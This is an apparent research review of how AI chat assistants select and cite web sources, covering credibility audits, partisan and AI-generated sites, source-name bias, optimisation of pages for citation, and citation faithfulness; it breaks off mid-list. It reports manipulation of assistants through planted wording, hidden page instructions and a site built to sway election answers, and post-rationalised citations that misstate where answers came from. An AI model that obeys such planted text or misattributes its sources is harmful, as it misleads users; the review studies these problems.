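*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested how four assistants handle misinformation. The researchers used 100 claims about health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local issues, all of which fact-checkers had debunked. In the second half of 2025, they put each claim to each assistant in six ways. They wrote half of the prompts as a fact-checker who wanted to verify the claim, and half as someone who already believed it. They graded the cited websites mainly with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that assesses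 news outlets, and left out sites with no rating.

| Assistant | Credible sources | Low-credibility sources | Sources per conversation | Conversations citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |

The remaining sources had intermediate ratings. Low-credibility sites made up only 2% of GPT-5's rated sources, but it cited so many pages that about one conversation in seven included a disinformation site. Perplexity's low figure may be due as much to its shorter source lists as to better selection. In answers about the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three quarters of which had ties to Russian propaganda outlets.

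A user's apparent beliefs made little difference. GPT-4o's share of low-credibility sources was 1.8% for the fact-checker and 2.7% for the believer, but the margins of error overlap. In the 58 of 600 conversations where GPT-5 switched to its slower "thinking" mode, 85.8% of sources were credible, compared with 69.8% in the other conversations. GPT-5 selected the mode itself, so the questions that triggered it may have had better sources available.

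Ordinary search, the natural baseline for these figures, also returns poor sources. Grossman and colleagues asked what each member of Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. Sites with medium or low credibility ratings made up 10.6% of the rated sources in Google Search, 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini, though only about half of the sources had a rating. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, compared chatbot answers with search results. The answers mostly cited state-controlled media at rates similar to those in the search links. The chatbots also failed less often than the search engines. A chatbot failed if it repeated a false narrative or left a false premise unchallenged, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information.

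Yang measured an outlet's political leaning by who shared its articles on Twitter, using accounts matched to US voter registrations. Left-leaning outlets received 14.5% of the news citations from OpenAI's models and about a quarter of those from Google's and Perplexity's. Right-leaning outlets received no more than 1.2% from any of the three companies' models. Most of the rest went to outlets Yang classed as centrist. The cited outlets were also largely reliable. Among news citations with a quality rating, 96.2% of OpenAI's, 92.2% of Google's and 89.7% of Perplexity's went to high-quality outlets.

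Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* similarly reports that chatbots cited credible but left-leaning sources when tested on claims checked by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the cited sources as generally credible, and the sources leaned left overall even after the researchers removed PolitiFact itself.

Users' choices give developers little incentive to change this mix. In 1,534 comparisons where people chose between two answers that both cited news, Yang found no statistically significant link between their choice and the outlets' political leaning or quality.

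### Pages written by AI

Reliability ratings apply to whole websites and give little information about how a particular page was written. Allaham and Diakopoulos therefore ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Most of the pages it flagged came from the long tail of rarely cited websites, and the 25 most cited websites supplied only 2.9%.

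The 16% estimate depends on the accuracy of Pangram, the AI-text detector. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts from before 2022 or on 200 texts that the researchers generated with recent models. But of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated content, it classified 31.4% as human-written. If AI wrote all of those articles, the true share of AI-generated pages among those cited is probably higher than 16%. An AI-generated page may still be accurate, and some of the pages Pangram flagged were on PubMed Central and other government websites.

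A share of 16% would be unremarkable if 16% of the relevant pages on the web were AI-generated. Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* by controlling for search rank. They found that Google's AI Overviews still cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones, on queries where bad information could harm a reader's health or finances. Most of the difference came from cited pages that were not among the retrieved search results. This may reflect how Google finds additional pages for an Overview, and it does not establish that the model prefers AI-generated text.

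### Partisan sites in election answers

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, several organisations tested whether chatbots would cite websites that political groups had made to look like local newspapers. American journalists call such sites "pink slime". NewsGuard's analysts published the most detailed test in Politico on September 25. They gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and that only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

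ChatGPT cited partisan sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, followed by Copilot and Perplexity (54.2% each), Claude (50%), Gemini (41.7%), Meta AI (37.5%) and Grok (29.2%). Each chatbot gave 24 answers, so the gap between Claude and Gemini is two answers. NewsGuard built the test around particular sites, so the overall rate of 48.2% doesn't estimate the rate for election questions in general. Only one of the roughly 80 answers that cited a partisan site labeled it as partisan, which is harder to explain by the choice of prompts.

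NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this result because it sells a browser extension, for $4.95 a month, that displays its reliability ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, the kind of label the audit found missing. But other journalists have reported similar problems. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) found that ChatGPT drew on sites of unknown origin that targeted important House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

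A single person can have a comparable effect. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, cites Washington Post tests involving the Ballot Brief, an AI-built website that one man set up to influence chatbots' election answers. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of answers to election questions and Copilot in 75%. Claude cited established nonprofit voter guides in the first round of tests, but by the second it was also frequently linking to the Ballot Brief.

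Better sources were available for at least some election questions. The States United Democracy Center, an American organisation that works on elections, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers from autumn 2025 and the following winter, and found that the assistants directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

### Why the counts do not explain the choice

Copilot's share of AI-generated sources was nearly four times ChatGPT's, for at least two possible reasons. Copilot's search may return more AI-generated pages, so even a random choice among the retrieved pages would produce a higher share. Or both products may retrieve similar pages, with Copilot's model citing the AI-generated ones more often. The first problem would call for a better search index and the second for changes to the model, but researchers can't tell which is present from the links in the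 answers alone. They also need a record of the retrieved pages, like the one Jiang and colleagues collected, or an experiment that gives every model the same pages.

The same difficulty affects the findings on political leaning. NewsGuard's test found left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the left-leaning networks had published far more often during the period, so search engines had more of their pages to find. Yang's results held up when adjusted for the question's topic and purpose and the user's country. But those adjustments could not show whether the search engine, the model or another component produced the imbalance, and Yang says the causes cannot be pinpointed from outside.

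Citation counts also do not show how much an assistant used each page. In the data from Zhen and colleagues, nearly 40% of the listed citations never appeared in the body of the answer. An audit that counts every listed link gives these citations the same weight as a page that supplied most of the text.

Sometimes an assistant doesn't cite a publisher because the publisher has blocked it. Grossman and colleagues identified 21 popular publishers, including the New York Times, Reuters and the BBC, that Google Search and AI Overviews each returned for at least 20 queries but Gemini never cited. All 21 blocked Google-Extended, which covers Gemini's use of pages as sources as well as AI training. An auditor who looked only at Gemini's citations might have mistaken the effect of these blocks for a bias against established news organisations. The same block probably explains why Gemini never cited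 the BBC in IPPR's test.

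## How models weigh competing and conflicting sources

Researchers can separate a model's choices from its search engine's by switching off the search and giving the model documents they have selected themselves. If two documents disagree, the answer shows which one the model followed. The researchers can then change one feature, such as the wording or the publisher's name, and see whether the answer changes. These experiments concern disagreements between documents, not between a document and what the model learned in training.

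### The effect of the text

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages that disagree on yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph from each side and told it to answer using only those paragraphs. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

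Wan and colleagues then had another model edit the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone left the win rate unchanged or lowered it. Adding an opening sentence that said the paragraph was about the question raised the win rate substantially. The models, which included Llama 2 and GPT-4, seemed to respond to relevance much more than to signs of credibility that matter to people. The evidence about what matters to people comes from earlier studies, not from readers of the same paragraphs.

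All of those models are old, but the finding on relevance has held up in newer ones. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes an experiment in which Vishwakarma and colleagues tested 18 factors on six models over 252,000 trials. A source's relevance to the query and its position in the context window had the most influence on which source the model cited first. Explicit prices and recent dates also had an effect, while formatting alone had little.

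### The effect of the source's name

Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication dates, so their models usually had no information about the publisher. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) instead kept the evidence equal and changed only the source. They built 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, products and other entities, with the two tables in each pair differing in one detail. In one pair, the first table gives the birth date of Sarah Kim, a small business owner, as October 15, 1986, and the second gives it as August 14, 1987. Because she is fictional, the model can't answer from its training data.

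The sources are invented too. They are government agencies (the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights"), local newspapers, named individuals and social media users with handles like @GrantedMortal7505. Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The model had to choose between answers A and B. The researchers read off the probability it gave each letter and rescaled the two to add up to 1. The source preference is then

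SP = P(A | tables with source labels) − P(A | tables without source labels)

Suppose that without labels a model gives the first table's date a probability of 0.60, only because it tends to pick the first option. The probability rises to 0.75 when the first table is credited to the civil registry and the second to a social media user, so SP is +0.15. The researchers then swap the order of the tables. The registry's date now has a probability of 0.40 without labels and 0.51 with them, so SP is +0.11. The average is +0.13, or 13 percentage points in favour of the registry. The labelled results alone (0.75 and 0.51) would mix the effect of the label with the effect of the order.

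All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one marked as having none. When two types of source competed, 11 of the 13 ranked both government agencies and newspapers above named people and social media users. The combined ranking put government first and newspapers second, and it stayed the same when Schuster and colleagues reworded the instructions or changed the answer letters to numbers.

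The models also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and users with more followers. When the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article numbers, the preference disappeared, so the models were not simply responding to a large number. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor substitute for measuring which sources its answers favor. Schuster and colleagues asked each model which of two sources was more credible, for 15 kinds of contrast. In 139 of the 195 cases, the model's stated preference was in the same direction as the preference in its answers but significantly stronger, and in 38 it was in the opposite direction. Wan and colleagues had similarly found little relation between a paragraph's win rate and the model's own rating of how convincing the paragraph was.

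### Repetition can reverse the ranking

Schuster and colleagues next set one government table against social media sources that agreed with each other. The table below shows the average change in source preference from when each side had one table.

| Social media evidence against one government table | Average shift (percentage points) | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 | Social media |
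| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 | Social media |
| One table credited to two users | 6.2 | Government |

Naming a second user moved the models' answers by 6 points, while repeating the first user's table moved them by 30. The models apparently responded to the number of copies in the context window and hardly at all to the number of sources, even though repetition, unlike a second independent source, is no reason to reconsider an answer. This could matter in a real search, where several candidate pages may carry the same press release or news agency report.

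Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore retrained one of the smallest models, Gemma 3 4B. They kept a frozen copy as a "teacher" and trained a "student" copy to match the teacher's probabilities. The student had to match them both when it saw the same two tables and when one table was repeated. The quantity that training minimised was

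L = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The second term teaches the student to answer as if the extra copy were not there, and the first keeps its other preferences from drifting.

The student model was trained with newspapers and named people as sources and tested with government agencies and social media users. The training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79%, from 45.9 to 9.6 points, when a repeated unattributed table competed with a government one. Without repetition, the student kept about 73% of the preference for government sources, which fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that one could delete the duplicates in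 such a simple setting, and that they do not know whether the method works with ordinary documents. The method also preserves the teacher model's preferences, including mistaken ones.

### Whether favouring official sources means judging evidence well

Schuster and colleagues made the two tables equally plausible, so the models could only use the source labels to choose between them. A careful person would probably choose the civil registry too. The government-first ranking therefore does not show that models are good judges of evidence, because the experiment did not test what they do when the label favors one table and the evidence favors the other.

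If a registry and an anonymous user disagree 100 times and the registry is right in 90, a model that always follows the registry scores 90%, which looks like good judgment. But suppose that in the other 10 cases the user has posted a photograph of the birth certificate and the registry has made a typing error. The model gets all 10 wrong, and its average score doesn't show why. Schuster and colleagues make a related point about their own ranking, which is that an individual can be the better source. Their example comes from a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

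The closest thing to a direct test is *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers to 12 models with live web search, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. A separate model, which could not see where an item came from, checked which of the user's requirements each item met. The researchers then compared items that met the same requirements in the same position to identify the websites each model favoured or avoided. Ten of the 12 models favoured Booking.com, for instance, and half avoided Expedia.

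They then looked at pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other, and counted the cases where the model selected only one of the two. These are the medians across models and types of request:

- The worse item won 2% of the time when the better one came from a favoured site and the worse one from an avoided site.
- It won 19% of the time when the model had no clear preference between the sites.
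- It won 68% of the time when the worse item came from the favoured site and the better one from the avoided site.

The models usually chose the worse item when the name and the evidence favored different items, although their choices in the first group alone would suggest excellent judgment.

Items from different sites may also differ in ways that a list of requirements misses, so Song and colleagues tested the effect of the name alone by swapping the sources shown for two items and leaving their titles and text unchanged. For all three types of request, every model selected the same item more often when it was shown with the favoured source name. For research papers, the increase ranged from 9 to 21 percentage points. The models were choosing a paper rather than deciding which of two papers was right, so the 68% figure is not an error rate for factual questions.

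The names of news outlets can have a similar effect. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 3,855 news events, using three articles per event from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted noticeably, and right-leaning articles were chosen more often under a left-leaning or centrist name. Telling the models not to be biased did little to reduce the tilt and sometimes made it stronger. Outlет names may therefore contribute to the left-leaning citations that audits have found, although the study covered mostly small models from 2024 and 2025.

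Publisher names matter more in some tasks than in others. Chen and Koudas asked the small models behind ChatGPT and Gemini to rank products using fixed descriptions and third-party excerpts. Revealing the excerpts' publishers changed the rankings only 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as rerunning the same prompt did, while revealing the product brands changed them 2.1 to 3.3 times as much. A publisher's name may matter more when the model is choosing between publishers' articles than when it is using their text to judge something else.

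There is also evidence that models consider whether a journal fits the subject. Khan and colleagues found that models chose a paper labeled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was medicine, but 19% of the time when it was computer vision. This is better than favoring the most famous journal on every subject, but it still relies on the journal's name, so it would fail on a poor medical paper in a good medical journal.

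Training can produce such a rule even if every training example is correct. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products from two invented shops. One shop had the better product in 80% of the examples. When the products were equally good, the trained models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time, up from about 50% before training. The rate stayed close to 50% when the models were trained on examples in which each shop had the better product half of the time.

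### Writing pages so that assistants cite them

If wording, position and names all affect which source prevails, publishers have a reason to adjust them. Generative engine optimisation is the practice of writing or changing pages so that AI assistants cite them or use their content. The best-known claim about it, that it can raise a page's visibility by up to 40%, comes from Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), whose paper named the practice.

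According to Martinez, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo five pages that Google had already found, one of which they had edited. They measured each page's share of the words in the answer, giving less weight to later passages. Adding quotations raised the edited page's share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. Because the model was given the page, the experiment could not show whether the edit would help a search engine find it. The five shares add up to 100%, so a gain for one page reduces the combined share of the others. When the researchers added citations instead, the share of a page in fifth place rose by 115%, while that of a page in first place fell by 30%.

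Later tests were less encouraging. *C-SEO Bench* (2025), by Puerto and colleagues, tested a range of methods across several subject areas and found most of them largely ineffective. According to Martinez, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant gain, none of them in question answering. Moving a page higher in the context window helped more than most rewrites. The gains from a method also shrank as more competitors adopted it.

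A rewrite can even reduce a page's chance of being cited, because that chance is a product of two others:

P(cited) = P(retrieved) × P(cited | retrieved)

If a rewrite raises a page's chance of being cited once retrieved from 30% to 35% but lowers its chance of being retrieved from 50% to 40%, its overall chance of being cited falls from 15% to 14%. Martinez reports a similar result from SAGEO Arena, a test system with 171,003 documents that includes the retrieval step. Optimising only the body text made pages about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 results and reduced final citations by 6%.

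*Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes the test closest to a consumer product. The researchers rewrote pages that ChatGPT had retrieved but not cited, put them online and told ChatGPT to fetch them, so the test did not measure retrieval. ChatGPT cited 48% of the rewritten pages and 39% of the originals. This is good evidence that wording affects whether an assistant cites a page it has fetched, at least for GPT-5 mini on 160 queries. Martinez found no technique in the 45 studies that had a stable effect, over time and across products, on whether assistants find a page.

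Some techniques are plainly manipulative. In one experiment Martinez describes, text designed to influence the model raised the recommendation rate of a nonexistent camera from 34% to 59%. Martinez would separate legitimate optimisation from manipulation by asking whether the facts remain true, the evidence is genuine, the page has no hidden instructions to the model, and the commercial purpose is open.

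### Being selected and shaping the answer

A page can win a citation and contribute almost nothing to the text. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, call the first outcome selection and the second absorption. They analysed 602 prompts on three products and gave each cited page they could download an influence score between 0 and 1:

influence = 0.20 × min(references ÷ 3, 1) + 0.15 × (1 − position of first reference) + 0.20 × share of paragraphs citing the page + 0.25 × word similarity + 0.20 × phrase overlap

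The position runs from 0 at the start of the answer to 1 at the end. The last two terms compare the page's wording with the answer's.

| Product | Citations per prompt | Mean influence | Median influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.9 | 0.271 | 0.261 |
| Google (AI Overviews/Gemini) | 12.1 | 0.058 | 0.052 |
| Perplexity | 16.4 | 0.065 | 0.033 |

ChatGPT cited the fewest pages and appeared to draw on each of them most, but part of that gap may come from how the score is calculated. A page referenced once in the answer's text scores at least 0.067 (a third of 0.20). The median scores for Google and Perplexity are below that, so the software found no reference in the text to at least half of their cited pages. Either those pages appeared only in a list of sources, or the software missed the references.

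Influence also varied by type of page. News sites supplied 16% to 31% of each product's citations, but their pages had an average influence of only 0.07, compared with 0.21 for encyclopedias. An assistant may cite a news story to show that something happened but take the explanation from another source.

Zhang and colleagues do not claim that a high score proves that the page influenced the answer. An answer can resemble a page because the model took the wording from it, because both repeat common knowledge, or because another retrieved page has the same text. Martinez suggests testing influence more directly by generating the answer with and without the page and checking which facts and wording change.

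## Whether a cited page supports the claim and was used

A cited page can support a sentence without having influenced it, as in the example of Claude Shannon's birth date, so researchers test support and influence separately.

### How a citation gets attached

In many systems, the model writes citations as it generates the answer. It receives numbered passages in its context window, with instructions to put a passage's number after any statement that the passage supports. The model predicts this number like any other token, so it can attach the wrong one or leave it out.

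In other systems, the model writes the answer first, and a program then searches for a passage that matches each statement. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on ambiguous factual questions, using a GPT-3.5 model. In one run, the model read five Wikipedia passages and cited them as it wrote. In the other, it answered from what it had learned in training, and a program cited the closest match for each sentence from 100 retrieved passages. The answers contained similar shares of the correct facts (40.4% and 38.3%), but the cited passages fully supported 73.6% of the sentences in the first run and only 26.7% in the second.

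Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a page cannot have influenced the answer if the program first retrieved it after the model finished writing. Some systems fall between the two methods. Cohere's Command R+, a model built for retrieval, predicts which documents are relevant and which to cite, writes the answer without citations, and then writes it again with citations.

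*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Citations API, a feature for developers, identifies the exact characters in the source document that each reference points to. A product can then show the reader that passage, which is easier to check than a link to a long page.

Even a genuine quote can fail to fully support the claim it is cited for. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models back up clinical claims with verbatim quotes, and scored only claims with at least one quote that passed a word-for-word check. GPT-5 mini's quotes supported 79.0% of these claims by a strict standard and 99.8% by a lenient one. For the older GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 36.2% and 87.4%.

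### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao and colleagues also created ALCE, a standard test that scores citations automatically. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant to a fully supported statement.

Let C be all the passages cited for a statement s, and let φ(text, s) equal 1 if the text entails s, meaning that anyone who accepts the text must also accept s. Otherwise φ equals 0. A model trained to judge entailment supplies these values. Then

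recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1; otherwise 0

precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not support the statement on its own and the other cited passages support it without that passage. A redundant citation still counts as precise if its passage supports the statement by itself, because people often cite several sources for an important claim.

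Suppose an assistant has three passages about an invented lighthouse. Passage A gives its opening year, 1874. Passage B dates its switch to electric light to 1931, and passage C dates the departure of its last keeper to 1968. The assistant writes four sentences:

| Sentence | Passages cited | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse opened in 1874. | A | 1 | A: 1 |
| It switched to electric light in 1931, and its last keeper left in 1968. | A, B, C | 1 | A: 0, B: 1, C: 1 |
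| The tower is 31 metres tall. | C | 0 | C: 0 |
| Visitors can climb it in summer. | None | 0 | Nothing to score |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the five citations are precise, so citation precision is 60%. In the second sentence, B and C each support only half of the statement, but both are needed to support all of it. Removing A would not affect that support.

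The scoring gives no credit when a sentence's citations support only part of it. If the second sentence had cited only B, its recall and B's precision would both be 0, even though B supports half of the sentence. The measures also don't test whether a statement is true. For example, the tower may really be 31 metres tall, and passage A may have the wrong opening year.

A high citation score doesn't guarantee a useful answer either. Gao and colleagues found that a system could score almost perfectly by copying the top search result and citing it, so ALCE also measures correctness and fluency. On questions that needed long explanations, even the best models they tested in 2023 lacked complete citation support about half the time.

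### From broken links to unsupported claims

Early audits of commercial products found similar problems. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), cited by Abbas, Zia and Windridge in *Cited but Unused* (2026), found full support for roughly half of the sentences written by generative search engines. Wu and colleagues (2025), whose work is summarised in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), later tested seven models and found that 50% to 90% of responses, depending on the model, contained something the cited sources did not fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. Rates per response look worse because a single unsupported statement counts against the whole response. If each statement independently had a 95% chance of being supported, a ten-statement answer would be fully supported only about 60% of the time.

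In early 2025, many citations did not lead to a working page. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight search tools in February and published the results in March in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. It took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. It chose excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results.

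Across 1,600 queries, the tools gave wrong answers more than 60% of the time, and every tool except Copilot answered wrongly more often than it declined to answer. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. In Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 citations led to error pages. The researchers ran each query only once, and few people ask a chatbot to identify the source of a paragraph. The test measured whether a tool could trace a text to its publisher, not whether it could support its own claims.

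*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) separated dead links from invented ones by looking up broken addresses in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An address counted as invented if the archive had no copy, even if the page had been real but nobody had archived it. By this measure, models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 generation invented between 3% and 13% of the addresses they cited.

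Deep-research products invented 10.7% of their addresses, against 4.8% for ordinary search models. But the test included only two such products, and their rates differed greatly, at 13.3% for Google's and 3.5% for OpenAI's. A fairly simple remedy is to give the model a tool for checking links. When Rao and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, the share of links that failed to open fell from 16.0% to 0.6%.

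Invented links are now rare in at least some ordinary use. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the same categories to answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and found that 1% to 2% of the cited addresses were invented. The larger problem now is cited pages that don't support the claim.

### How often cited pages support the claim in 2026

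Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected Google's AI Overviews for 3,611 health questions between September 16 and 18, 2026, for *Does the Citation Matter?* A program compared each cited statement with the pages attached to it, but it was too strict. It disagreed with human coders on 19 of 100 statements, and in 16 of those the coders found support that it had missed. After correcting for the program's mistakes, the researchers estimated that the pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements.

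Agnoli and colleagues left out a statement if the readable pages did not support it and another cited page would not open. This probably also pushed the estimate up, because it excluded possible failures but no successes. In one clear failure, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the Overview advised keeping the child awake. That instruction appeared on none of the cited pages.

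Overviews with better-supported statements were not more accurate when scored against criteria written by physicians. Citation support is therefore a poor way to judge whether medical advice is right, at least in this product.

Amani and colleagues obtained 171,264 real conversations from 613 users of the four chatbots. They also ran 1,000 of the users' prompts through the developer interfaces, using models such as GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They split the answers into single claims and looked for support in the citation immediately after each claim, then in the answer's other citations, and then in uncited search results. The adjacent citation supported 30% to 46% of the claims. Because the total includes claims with no citation, this share should be lower than one for cited claims alone.

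Many of the claims that the adjacent citation did not support were supported by another page the model had retrieved. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any retrieved page. In ChatGPT's answers, these unsupported claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

Long research reports have similar problems. Onweller and colleagues gave 130 research questions to 14 models running in the same research agent, a program that lets a model search repeatedly before it writes. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of citations led to a page on the right topic. But the cited page supported the specific claim in only 39% of cases for GPT-5 mini, 48% for GPT-5.4, and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, the highest of the 11. The researchers used their own agent, so the deep-research products that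 companies sell may do better or worse.

Onweller and colleagues found that cited pages supported two models' claims less often when the models were allowed to use their tools more times. GPT-5.4's support rate was 79% with a limit of 2 uses, 46% with 10 and 17% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers suspect that models confuse facts from different pages after reading many of them.

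The method may exaggerate both the low rates and the decline. When several uncited sentences came before a cited one in the same passage, the software applied the citation to all of them. The researchers also cut pages to 5,000 characters when judging relevance. If they did the same when judging support, they would have missed evidence further down the page. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports that checking only a fixed opening portion of a source makes the rate of unsupported citations look several times higher.

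The measured success rate of citations also depends on whether partial support counts. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real biomedical sources by GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. The source fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in another 46.7%, so counting partial support raises the success rate from 37% to 84%. The remaining 15.9% of citations pointed to the wrong source. With a second model as judge, that share was 10.6%.

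Martinez reports a more favourable result from Xu and colleagues (2026), who found insufficient support for about 11% of 98,020 claims. Strict checking alone cannot explain the large gap between this result and the health study's, and the questions probably differed in difficulty. None of these figures is a general error rate for assistants, but they all indicate that a working link to a page on the right subject is weak evidence that the page contains the claim.

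### When a supporting page was not used

Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the claim, and it influenced what the model wrote. Checking whether a document supports a claim does not show whether the model used it.

Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalisation for when a model answers from parametric memory and then finds a page that supports the answer. The citation is then correct but unfaithful. Post-rationalisation can also produce a wrong citation. For example, a model that answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany might cite a page about the city's nightlife merely because it contains the word "Berlin".

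A correct but unfaithful citation still lets a reader confirm the fact. But a model answering from memory might have given the same answer even if the cited page had contradicted it. This risk matters most when the facts have changed since the model's training.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, searched a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, for the process that produces a citation. They asked each question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant document. They copied internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, from one run into the other. They then measured how much each copy changed how likely the model was to open a citation bracket rather than end the sentence.

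Van Dort and Heuss studied what leads a model to cite a document. When the document stated that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, an important early step was matching "Uganda" in the document with "Uganda" in the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences on whether it cited the document. They conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering and rely on shallow cues such as matching names. They tested only one model on simple factual questions, so larger models may work differently.

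### Moving a citation by planting words

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation by having Command R+ answer questions with citations, adding a short phrase that the model had cited to a different document, and asking again. The phrase was typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and gave no reason to cite the document. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if it came from an unrelated search, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

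The last figure is hard to interpret, because a model may go on citing a document it had already cited, with or without the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore added a control:

attributable rate = P(cites the document | words planted) − P(cites the document | words not planted)

In one example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still in its context window.

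For relevant documents that the model had not cited before, the attributable rate was 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. On two of the four sets, about one citation in seven moved to the altered document. Some of these moves may be defensible, because the document does contain the planted words and a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite it. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this explanation applied.

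Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether rewarding correct answers makes citations more faithful. Developers increasingly train search models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, often for a correct final answer. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three models that others had trained from it in this way. None of the three had significantly more faithful citations than Qwen2.5-7B on any set of questions, and R-Search was significantly worse on one, by 3.0 percentage points.

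The result makes sense, because the reward did not depend on whether the citation was right. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so it could have missed a small improvement. The models also worked from supplied passages instead of searching as they had learned to do, and their citations might improve when they choose their own pages.

### Changing a fact to see which source the model follows

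The planting test examines where a citation goes. Abbas and colleagues tested where the answer itself came from, by changing a fact in the retrieved passages:

1. The model answers a question from five Wikipedia passages and cites them.
2. The researchers find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
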